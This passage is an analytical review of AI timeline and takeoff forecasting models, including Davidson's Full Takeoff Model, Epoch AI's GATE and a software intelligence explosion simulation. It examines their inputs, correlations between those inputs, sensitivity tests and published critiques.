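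Their baseline estimate of the elasticity uses raw compute as the research input. The alternative uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models, because findings from small experiments may not carry over to big models.

| Data used | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
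| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two sets of estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If research depends on the amount of raw compute, they were shifting toward the cheaper input, as expected if compute and labor are substitutes. If it depends instead on the number of near-frontier experiments, they were spending a growing share on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that labor couldn't replace it.

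Neither set of estimates is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. They describe the baseline estimate as robust, but it falls to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when they calculate compute prices differently. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, but not statistically distinguishable from it.

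The gap between the two main estimates is about eight times the baseline's standard error of 0.34, so a distribution based on that standard error would leave out most of the uncertainty. Averaging the estimates gives 1.24, a value that neither model supports, so it would make more sense to mix the two models, with a weight on each. A forecaster would still have to decide how the elasticity is correlated with r, because Whitfill and Wu didn't estimate λ and β from the same data. The elasticity and r are unlikely to be independent, since the error from leaving compute out of an estimate of r depends partly on how well labour can replace compute.

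### When AI does the research

All these estimates describe research by humans. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, and the data on US productivity end in 2014. AI systems doing research might duplicate each other's work more than humans do, or coordinate better, and either would change λ.

The tight estimate of r would then be much less useful. In the US data, the errors in the estimates of λ and β are strongly correlated because research input and productivity grew together, but the parameters themselves need not change together. If AI changes λ but not β, the forecaster needs to know β by itself, which the data do not provide. In the US example, one standard error either side of the estimate puts r between 0.20 and 0.31. If AI researchers had a λ of exactly 1, whatever the human value was, r would be 1/β and the same calculation would give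 a range of 0.13 to 0.34, which is about twice as wide even though the new λ is known exactly.

AI may also create new links between inputs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better technology makes compute more productive in research and shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Each effect has its own elasticity, and data from before AI did research provide little information about the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives several reasons why the feedback from AI's abilities to further progress could weaken over time, including shortages of human labour and of compute for experiments or training. A constant estimated from years without such shortages would not capture this weakening.

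### Scenarios without probabilities

Some economists work through scenarios instead of estimating a distribution. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task a human can. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises their four main scenarios and says they differ mainly in the distribution of task complexity, which is how many tasks are hard to automate, and how hard.

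In Korinek and Suh's model, automation pushes wages down while capital accumulation pushes them up. In their "aggressive AGI" scenario, few tasks are very complex, so AI automates everything within five years. Growth speeds up, but wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. In another scenario, output and wages both keep rising at about the pace of the past century.

Within each of the four scenarios, the model's equations link automation, capital, output and wages, so readers can see what would follow from a given distribution of tasks. The scenarios come without probabilities, so they don't show how likely wages are to collapse. Giving each scenario a 25% chance would be a new forecast with no basis in the simulations. The scenarios also don't show whether fast automation is likely to coincide with other changes, such as a faster build-up of capital.

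For capital, though, Korinek and Suh prove a result that doesn't need a probability. Under fairly general assumptions about how people save, the effect of automation on output and wages lies between two extremes, one in which the capital stock never changes and one in which it adjusts instantly. These bounds are similar to the ones Ferson and colleagues calculated for the pressure tank. A reader who doubts Korinek and Suh's assumptions about how fast capital responds can still use the bounds. But they apply only to a given path of automation, and AI timeline models are trying to forecast how fast automation will happen.

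## The Full Takeoff Model, 2023

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model calculates the pace of automation, which Korinek and Suh take as given. The model starts with the training requirement from the biological anchors report, but hardware, software and spending depend on what AI can already do instead of following preset curves. AI's abilities in turn depend on all three. Open Philanthropy published Davidson's report in 2023, and Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. Davidson also specified correlations between the inputs, which Cotra had not done.

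The model forecasts when AI could "readily" automate a given share of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from each task in 2020. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of the study, defines "readily" to mean that organisations could profitably adapt the work to AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. The AI need not have been deployed yet, so its economic effects may come later than the forecast dates.

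### From compute to output

At each time step, the model uses the effective compute of the largest training run to determine the share of tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 is enough for all of them.

As in METR's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. If AI takes over a share f and only matches the people it replaces, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1−f). AI can soon do far more than that, because companies can run many copies. How much the extra work helps depends on a parameter, ρ, which measures how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, output rises by a factor of:

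1/(1−f)^(1−1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's mathematical account of the model, gives separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation is available in the next time step, so these quantities are endogenous, or determined within the model. Labour and general productivity are exogenous, meaning they follow paths the modeller sets in advance.

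Some tasks need machinery, whether people or AI do them. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra capital would raise GDP only about sixfold, but would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the limit is instead the computing power available for experiments.

### From research back to compute

Research feeds back into effective compute according to Jones's law of diminishing returns. Davidson fitted the law to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending gives about five doublings of computation per dollar for hardware and about 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software. If cumulative software spending grows by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

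Hardware progress reacts slowly because it depends on cumulative spending. If the growth rate of yearly spending on hardware research jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending still takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%.

The model multiplies the human contribution to research by AI's contribution. If rising investment doubles the human input to hardware research and AI doubles what that input achieves, the total research input rises fourfold. Better software and cheaper hardware then allow a larger training run, which automates more tasks. Automation also speeds up economic growth, which pays for bigger training runs. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster.

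In a third loop, advances in AI attract more investment. Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, the labour and capital in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour in software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on AI chips doubles about every three years.

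Wake-up works like a shared variable because its date determines when all these growth rates change. Across the 10,000 runs, the median date is 2036, but wake-up comes before 2027 in a tenth of runs and after 2083 in another tenth. Davidson calls the investment assumptions "hacky" because nobody in the model decides whether an investment is worth making.

### How much the loops change

Davidson arrived at the median takeoff time in stages:

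| Version | Years from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with automation | 5 |
| Monte Carlo median, after excluding contradictory inputs | 4 |
| Monte Carlo median, if research may also be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

Automation thus makes takeoff about two and a half times as fast. Davidson explains the size of the effect with a toy calculation. Suppose that when a share x of the distance to full automation remains, AI makes progress 1/x times as fast. Covering the last 0.8 of the distance then takes 0.8 units of time without AI's help, but only 0.8²/2, or 0.32, with it.

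The loops also make the trends accelerate together. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time is 2.7 years for computation per dollar and 2.4 years for software efficiency. One year before, they are 0.3 and 0.2 years. (Each median comes from its own ranking of the runs, so no single run need contain both.)

Feedback explains only part of the ten-year difference between Cotra's median date and Davidson's. In the best-guess scenario, Davidson attributes about six years to help from early AI and two to faster growth in training budgets. The model also allows a less capable AI to think for longer in place of a larger training run, which brings the date forward by about five years. Other changes push the date back, and Davidson's target is harder to reach than Cotra's.

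### How Epoch AI drew the inputs

Davidson gave each input a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. According to the Open Philanthropy report, half the draws lie between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half the distribution is log-uniform, so a draw is as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

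The training requirement is the exception. Davidson used Cotra's distribution but multiplied every value by ten, because full automation is a more demanding standard than TAI. He also cut the probability that AGI needs more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%.

The instructions for Epoch AI's published code, the *Full Takeoff Model*, define the three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which would put a tenth of the draws outside the range, whereas Davidson writes that draws never fall outside it. Davidson's report gives a median date of 2043 and a median takeoff of 2.9 years, while Epoch AI's mathematical description gives 2045 and 3.6 years. The two documents may describe different versions of the simulation, but neither explains the discrepancy.

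Epoch AI's code draws correlated inputs, using rank correlations from a spreadsheet tab. The tab sets these correlations between "buckets", apparently groups of related inputs. The instructions don't explain how the code produces the correlated draws. One standard method is to draw correlated values from normal distributions and replace each with the value at the same percentile of the input's own distribution. This correlates the inputs without changing their individual distributions.

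Davidson lists the most important correlations in words and leaves the coefficients to a linked spreadsheet:

| Inputs | Strength | How they move | Davidson's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in different areas of AI | Strong | Together | If spending on software research grows fast, spending on hardware research probably will too |
| Training requirement and effective compute gap | Medium | Together | If AGI needs an expensive kind of training, cheaper AI is more likely to manage 20% of tasks well before it |
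| Training requirement and growth of investment | Medium | In opposite directions | If AGI is easier to train, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster |

In a footnote, Davidson writes that he thinks he "overestimated the correlations" and so made extreme outcomes too common. The hard limits on each input have the opposite effect, making extreme outcomes too rare. He doesn't estimate which error is larger.

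### The requirement and the gap

The effective compute gap is the increase in effective compute needed to go from 20% to 100% automation, and Davidson had only weak evidence for its size. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which would make it about five powers of ten. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two. But if AI can do 20% of tasks after training on ten-second problems and needs month-long problems to learn the rest, the difference in problem length alone adds about five.

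Long training problems would also raise the training requirement for full automation, which is Davidson's main reason for correlating that requirement with the gap. The two inputs would be dependent even without a specified correlation, because the simulation redraws every input except the training requirement until they no longer imply that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Davidson exempted the training requirement because Cotra had already discounted values that some company would probably have reached, so redrawing it would count that evidence twice.

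A rough calculation shows how tightly the redrawing ties the gap to the AGI requirement. The model's code also uses the gap to set the requirements for low levels of automation. Measured in powers of ten, automation of 1% of tasks starts about 1.47 gaps below the full requirement. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If AGI needs 10^29 FLOP, which is 4.5 powers of ten above that run, the gap can be at most about three powers of ten. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, the gap can be nearly eight. This limit would remain even if the specified correlation were set to zero. Across all the model's runs, the redrawing lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 powers of ten.

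Pairing wide gaps with high requirements spreads out takeoff times but pulls the dates of full automation closer together. A wider gap makes takeoff longer. For a given requirement, it also brings full automation forward, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up research. Under this pairing, the speedup is larger when AI is harder to build, which narrows the range of dates.

Three of Davidson's scenarios, compared with Cotra's dates for the same requirements, are consistent with this:

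| Requirement for full automation | Gap (powers of ten) | Cotra's date | Davidson's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

The dates span 19 years in Cotra's model and 12 in Davidson's. Any fixed gap would produce some of this narrowing, because AI's help shortens long waits more than short ones, but Davidson notes that the shifts are very sensitive to the gap.

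The correlation between the requirement and investment has the opposite effect. It pairs low requirements with fast spending growth and high requirements with slow growth, which moves early dates earlier and late dates later. It isn't obvious which of the two correlations affects the range of dates more. To find out, one would have to run the model without them, and none of the four sets of results on Epoch AI's website includes such a run. They cover the main Monte Carlo analysis, an aggressive version, the importance of each parameter, and a comparison of scenarios.

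### Results

The table shows the year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and how many years it takes to get there from 20% of those tasks, in Davidson's main and aggressive analyses.

| Percentile | Year, main | Takeoff, main | Year, aggressive | Takeoff, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 0.3 | 2024.8 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 2027.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
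| 50% | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054.9 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 28.0 | 2100 or later | 20.0 |

The takeoff figures cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100, which is 89% of runs in the main analysis. In most of the excluded runs, AGI is very hard to build, and these runs tend to have wide gaps and slow progress. Including them in the table would probably lengthen the tail of takeoff times.

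Roughly 15% of takeoffs in the main analysis last less than a year. Davidson attributes most of them to a narrow gap and ample room to increase the share of the world's chips used in a single training run. When he wrote, that share could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but he expected this to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030. If AGI is easy to build, companies start crossing the gap while they can still increase spending quickly, and if the gap is also narrow, the extra spending takes them most of the way across. In other fast takeoffs, AI has already automated much of AI research by the time it can do 20% of other work.

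The aggressive analysis changes only the distribution of the training requirement, lowering its median from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP. This makes the median date almost ten years earlier and shortens the median takeoff by over a year. If the correlation settings stayed the same, they can't explain the shorter takeoff, because rank correlations depend only on order. The middle requirement, though 100,000 times lower, still goes with middling values of the other inputs. The shorter takeoff must then come from the redrawing rule, which excludes more of the wide gaps, and from the equations, for instance through the extra room to increase spending.

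In his personal forecast, Davidson adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mainly because progress might come in jumps. He otherwise expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the model, because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks. These adjustments leave the median at three years but raise the 90th percentile to 20 years.

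### Moving one input at a time

Epoch AI also tested how much each input matters. According to the instructions for its code, the program sets each input in turn to its conservative and then its aggressive value, keeps the others at their best guesses, and ranks the inputs by the difference in takeoff time. Davidson concluded from these results that the training requirement matters most for takeoff speed, followed by the gap. The penalty for having many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research come next.

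A simplified takeoff calculation shows that this method cannot detect the effect of inputs moving together. Suppose the gap is 1, 4 or 8 powers of ten, and AI crosses it at 0.5, 1 or 2 powers of ten a year. With the middle values, takeoff takes four years.

| What changes | Shortest takeoff (years) | Longest takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap only | 1 | 8 |
| Speed only | 2 | 8 |
| Both, with narrow gaps at high speed | 0.5 | 16 |
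| Both, with narrow gaps at low speed | 2 | 4 |

One-at-a-time testing produces the first two rows, which are the same whatever the correlation between gap and speed. The other two rows show that the correlation can make the range of outcomes much wider or much narrower. In logarithms, the spread of the takeoff time T is exactly:

variance(log T) = variance(log gap) + variance(log speed) − 2 × covariance(log gap, log speed)

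The test measures how much the gap and the speed each contribute on their own, but not their covariance. That covariance is probably negative in Davidson's simulation, so the last term adds to the spread.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft warned that measuring an input's effect while the other inputs are at their default values can be misleading if the effect differs at other values. The reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over all values of the others and testing pairs of inputs for interactions. The reviewer also suggested calculating the correlation between each input and the result across the Monte Carlo runs. This would capture dependence between inputs but wouldn't isolate cause and effect, since an input that does nothing by itself could still correlate with fast takeoff because it tends to accompany a narrow gap. The published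 analysis still changes one input at a time, and Epoch AI itself calls it "superficial".

### Disputed links inside the model

The reviewer also objected to multiplying hardware by software. In the model, an algorithm that doubles efficiency does so at any scale. But *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites a comparison in which the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older neural network design, grows with compute raised to the power 0.18. Going from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would then multiply that advantage by about 150, and the combined advantage of three such breakthroughs by a few million.

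A single comparison is weak evidence for extrapolating over twelve orders of magnitude. But if the reviewer is right, hardware progress makes software progress more valuable, and the model omits a link that could make its forecast dates considerably earlier. Cotra's assumption that algorithms improve fastest for the anchors with the highest requirements is consistent with such a link.

The reviewer thought Davidson had probably underestimated the gap. Several of Davidson's lines of evidence give only a minimum size for the gap, and the reviewer argued that he should have used the largest minimum instead of something like an average. A wider gap would make takeoff slower, but the reviewer still expected takeoff to be faster and earlier than in the model, because new algorithmic tricks might bypass much of the gap.

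Another dispute concerns Davidson's claim that, for a fixed training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that early AI then has more time to speed up research. A later critic replied that this holds only if whatever slows takeoff doesn't also delay AGI. For example, practical obstacles to automation might slow takeoff by widening the gap, and also make it harder for AI to compensate for scarce human work.

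To test this, the critic raised the gap from four to seven powers of ten and lowered ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25, among other changes. Under the formula for unlimited AI labour, the new ρ means that automating half of research tasks can yield at most about a 3.5-fold gain, down from eightfold. In the critic's version, takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later, even though the training requirement is the same. Davidson's claim holds when only the gap changes, but real-world evidence will often change our view of several inputs at once.

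The same critic found an unintended link in the code. The gap also determines the early part of the automation curve, so a user can't make the hardest tasks harder without affecting the easiest ones. Raising the full requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and the gap from four to seven powers of ten leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged but lowers the requirement for 5% automation more than tenfold. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, so making the last tasks harder also brings investment forward. Davidson defended part of this link, arguing that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they are probably close together below it too.

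### What later data did to the dates

John Crox based his forecast on two changes to Davidson's model. Using Epoch AI's faster growth rates for effective compute moved the best-guess date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement alone moved it from 2040 to 2032. With both changes, the model reached full automation in late 2028. Crox's overall estimate is about 2030, which allows for slower scenarios.

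Separately, the two changes save roughly five and eight years, but together they save only about eleven, because each power of ten removed from the requirement saves less time when effective compute grows faster. Adding the separate results would give a date about two years too early.

Crox calculated the new requirement from the abilities of existing AI. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's automation curve, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six powers of ten more effective compute, so full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This is nearly four powers of ten below Davidson's best guess and much closer to the median of his aggressive analysis. The 2.5% is the weakest number in the calculation, and Crox said it was hard to ground in data.

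This method derives the requirement from the position of current AI and the length of the curve instead of treating it as a separate input, so a longer curve automatically means a higher requirement. Davidson had specified only a medium correlation between curve length and the requirement. Crox's conservative scenario lengthens the curve to eight powers of ten, which raises the requirement to 10^35 FLOP, and also slows the growth of compute and algorithms. Full automation then arrives around 2035. The aggressive scenario shortens the curve to four and a half powers of ten, keeps growth at its recent pace, and reaches full automation by the end of 2026. As with Cotra's alternative forecasts, every major input within each scenario moves in the same direction, and neither scenario comes with a probability.

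Epoch AI's own successor to the model, *GATE*, also derives automation from effective compute, but embeds it in a fuller model of the economy.

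## GATE and estimates of a software intelligence explosion, 2025

Davidson's wake-up rule raises investment in AI whether or not the extra spending would pay off. *GATE* replaces that rule with a decision-maker who looks ahead and invests more when the expected return is higher. Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden instead left out the economy and simulated only AI research, using three main inputs.

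### An investor who looks ahead

The decision-maker in GATE is a "social planner", a device economists use to find the best use of an economy's resources. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. It also divides the available effective compute between training new AI and running existing AI. It makes these choices to maximise a typical household's well-being over time, discounting future well-being by 5% a year.

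Spending on chips and research determines the stock of effective compute. The largest training run then determines f, the share of tasks that AI can automate:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

C is the effective compute of that run, adjusted upwards because AI can do more if it thinks for longer. T is the effective compute required for full automation, and C₀ is the level at which automation starts to rise above its initial 10%. The compute left over for running AI determines how many "digital workers" are added to the human workforce. Human and digital workers together produce the output that the planner divides up the following year.

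GATE solves for all years together, because the right amount to spend on chips in 2025 depends on what AI will earn decades later. The program starts with a guess for each of five independent choices in every year of the simulation, which makes 800 numbers for a typical run of 160 years. It then repeatedly adjusts all of them in the direction that raises total well-being, a method known as gradient descent. By default, the planner knows the future exactly, including that AI will eventually automate everything.

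This foresight leads to enormous early investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI under full automation. Reaching full automation sooner is worth so much that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, even though the model makes it very expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly. For comparison, the major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024, by GATE's own estimate.

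The planner's foresight also makes the effect of each input depend on the others. If chip research is more productive than expected, the same money buys more compute in a model with preset spending. In GATE, the planner also changes how much it spends, possibly years in advance, by an amount that depends on how soon automation will yield returns.

### How GATE's inputs move together

Like the feedback in other models, this joint solution does not determine which input values belong together. Users of GATE's web page set the inputs by hand or choose a preset that puts the parameters at their median, 5th or 95th percentile.

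Like Cotra's conservative and aggressive forecasts, the outer bundles move many inputs at once, and their labels are easy to misread. Epoch AI's online documentation names the training requirement, the gap, and the returns to hardware research and to software research as the four most important inputs. If these were independent, all four would fall in the most pessimistic 5% of their ranges once in 160,000 draws. A bundle of 5th-percentile inputs therefore doesn't give a 5th-percentile forecast unless the inputs are almost perfectly dependent.

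GATE links some inputs through their definitions. Davidson set the effective compute gap in powers of ten, while GATE sets it as a fraction, 55% by default, of the distance on a log scale between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (about 5 × 10^25 FLOP) and the requirement for full automation. With the default requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP, the gap is about 5.9 powers of ten. It is 4.0 at the low end of GATE's range for the requirement (10^33 FLOP) and 8.4 at the high end (10^41 FLOP). A higher requirement therefore widens the gap automatically, and the gap can't extend below the AI of 2025. Davidson needed a specified correlation and a redrawing rule to get roughly the same effects.

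In GATE's paper, software efficiency grows each year by θ × S^(−β) × I^λ, where I is research spending and θ is a constant set so that the formula matches current growth of 70% a year. The value of θ therefore depends on λ. With $5 billion of spending and a λ of 0.14, θ is about 0.031. A user who doubled λ without recalculating θ would raise the formula's current growth rate from 70% to about 1,600% a year.

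The online documentation avoids this by having users set r and the current growth rate instead of the paper's β and θ. If β and θ are then calculated from those inputs, changing λ changes both, and the model still matches the growth we observe today. This is an easy way to handle dependence because nobody has to estimate a correlation.

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as forecasts conditional on the chosen settings, not as its own predictions. Neither the paper nor the documentation assigns probabilities to them. The paper encourages other researchers to vary the parameters systematically, and the documentation says Epoch AI plans to release a sensitivity analysis.

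A full Monte Carlo simulation of GATE would be difficult. A year after the release, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described GATE as having more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solver and add-ons that can make it especially unstable. The solver may fail at extreme settings, and an earlier version of Epoch AI's documentation advises users to check surprising results by changing the settings slightly. Positive correlations between inputs would produce more runs with several extreme values at once, where the solver is least reliable. Discarding the failed runs would cut off the tails that the simulation was supposed to measure.

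### What changes GATE's results

With *GATE*'s default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible". Growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only about 30% of tasks, but passing 30% requires AI to do 50% to 70% of them. In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI also reports that even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

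Three optional add-ons make the model's projections more conservative. The "R&D wedge" makes the planner underrate the benefits of research, as a company might if competitors could copy its discoveries. The second prevents people from moving to new work when AI automates their task. The third makes investors uncertain about how far automation can go.

GATE's investor uncertainty add-on represents investors' doubts about how far automation can go, not uncertainty about the forecast itself. The user lists several possible ceilings on automation and sets the probability that investors assign to each, but the simulation always follows the highest ceiling on the list. In the documentation's example, investors start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, 30% that it stops at 80%, and 20% that it never stops. When AI passes the halfway mark, the documentation splits the discarded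 50% equally between the other two outcomes, which gives probabilities of 55% and 45%. The formula in the paper instead rescales the remaining probabilities to 60% and 40%, as the standard rules of probability require. Under either rule, investors only ever become more optimistic about automation. The add-on can show how much caution delays investment, but not how likely automation is to stall.

In their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) tried other settings on the web page. The table combines their results with those of Potlogea and Ho.

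| Change from the default settings | Result |
|---|---|
| R&D wedge of 10 | AI investment in 2025 barely changes from 24% of world output |
| The same wedge, plus a 50% belief that automation stops at 30% of tasks | AI investment in 2025 falls to about 15% |
| All three add-ons | 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks, and above 30% around full automation |
| Gap fraction of 40% instead of 55% | The surge in growth comes in 2028 instead of 2027 |
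| The most pessimistic settings Benzell could enter | 10% growth in 2030 |

These single scenarios don't show what each add-on contributes. Potlogea and Ho don't report a run with investor uncertainty alone, so it may have a large effect by itself or only when combined with the wedge.

### Objections to GATE

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such fast growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They are more troubled that no permitted setting seems to produce a future without a takeoff. They also object that GATE assumes a single planner who captures all the gains from automation and never duplicates work, whereas competing companies each train their own models. Benzell would divide the training compute among the five leading companies, but concedes that this might push the timeline back by only a year. Another complaint is that GATE uses one number for how well any task can substitute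 for any other. Benzell wouldn't know how to begin estimating it for tasks as different as trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

In response to several criticisms of this kind, Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE leaves out market power, robotics and the slow spread of new technology. But they point out that other critics find the model too conservative, and they worry that adding more and more bottlenecks would amount to forcing it to give a particular answer. They can't fully explain why actual investment is so far below the model's, but they take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

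The difference could equally be evidence about the inputs. Investors in GATE act on their expectations, so today's spending should provide some information about the requirement, the gap and the returns to research. A modeller could give less weight to combinations of inputs that imply investment a hundred times too high, much as Davidson redrew inputs that implied too much automation to date. This would make the inputs dependent on each other and probably favour slower scenarios. How much slower depends on how far we trust investors to have anticipated automation.

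### Why GATE has no software explosion

Some AI researchers wanted GATE to allow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without more chips or a bigger economy. Potlogea and Ho reply that such an explosion, as people usually imagine it, isn't possible in GATE. In the model, software could improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000%.

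The research input in GATE is money, so AI helps research only by making the world richer. With a λ of 0.14, making software progress ten times as fast takes about 14 million times as much spending. The model also makes the rate of software progress proportional to the remaining share of the distance to a fixed limit, measured in powers of ten, so progress slows as software approaches the limit. By default, the limit is only four powers of ten above the software of 2025.

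Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, make the opposite assumptions. Their simulation starts when AI can do all AI research, and it holds computing power fixed. Better software then acts as extra research labour. Three inputs drive the results:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress once AI does all the research | 2 to 32 times |
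| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Remaining distance to the limits of software efficiency | 6 to 16 powers of ten |

Each input has a log-uniform distribution, which puts the medians at about 8, 1.2 and 10. The range for r is much wider than most of the estimates from historical data, partly because it also has to account for the change from human to AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten do. A year of progress here means the progress made in a year at the recent pace, from chips and software combined.

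### If high returns go with distant limits

A simplified version of the model shows how much dependence between these inputs could matter. Suppose that AI has recently progressed by one power of ten of effective compute a year, half of it from software. Jones's law then implies that after software has improved by x powers of ten, its speed of improvement, also in powers of ten a year, is:

speed = 0.5 × initial speed-up × 10^(λ × (1 − 1/r) × x)

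The exponent is positive when r is above 1. The calculation below sets λ to 0.4, the value for research labour that GATE takes from the chess program Stockfish. It also has progress stop abruptly at the limit, whereas Davidson and Houlden have it slow down gradually. The initial speed-up is independent of the other two inputs throughout.

| How r and the distance to the limit go together | Three years of progress within one | Ten years of progress within one |
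|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 18% |
| Rank correlation of 0.5 | 58% | 25% |
| Always high together | 58% | 34% |
| Always opposite | 58% | 2% |

The independent case comes close to both published probabilities. This suggests that Davidson and Houlden also drew r and the distance independently, but the calculation is too rough to prove it.

Dependence between r and the distance to the limit doesn't affect the chance of the smaller explosion, because three years of progress requires three orders of magnitude and even the nearest limit is six away. Ten years of progress requires both a limit more than ten orders of magnitude away, which has a 48% chance, and an r high enough to make that progress within the year. If high values of the two go together, the chance of meeting both conditions is nearly double what it would be if they were independent.

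There is good reason to expect some positive dependence, because good ideas should run out sooner in a field that is close to its limits, which lowers r. In GATE's formula, for example, a nearby limit slows software progress well before software reaches it. An estimate of r based on that slowdown would be low if it didn't allow for the limit. Learning that r is high should therefore make a distant limit somewhat more likely.

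A high r can also reduce the distance, which is measured from the moment AI takes over all the research, because faster progress before then uses up some of the room for improvement. This effect is probably smaller, since software that improved twice as fast as it has recently would use up only two extra powers of ten in four years, while the range for the limit spans ten. A moderate positive correlation seems more reasonable than independence, and in this calculation it raises the chance of the larger explosion from a little under a fifth to about a quarter.

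The initial speed-up and r are probably correlated, because both depend on λ. If automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 and β is 0.25, a λ of 0.3 speeds up research eightfold and gives an r of 1.2, while a λ of 0.5 speeds it up about 32-fold and gives an r of 2. If these two inputs always moved together and the distance stayed independent, the chance of ten years of progress within one year would rise from 18% to about 23%. This change is smaller than the limit can produce, because a fast start partly makes up for a low r.

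### Objections to the limits

Readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* questioned its range for the limits of software improvement. The estimate came from asking various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review their answers. Replying to one reader, an author agreed that the uncertainty was "way bigger" than in the Monte Carlo simulation and that a wider range would put more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions". Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, had made a similar point.

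In the simplified model, the effect of a wider range for the distance to the limits depends on the size of the explosion. Widening the range from 6–16 to 3–32 powers of ten leaves the median unchanged. With independent draws, the chance of ten years of progress in one year stays at about 18% or 19%, but the chance of fifteen years of progress in one year rises from about 2% to 12%, because the original range hardly allows for limits far enough away for that much progress.

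## The AI 2027 timelines and takeoff models, April 2025

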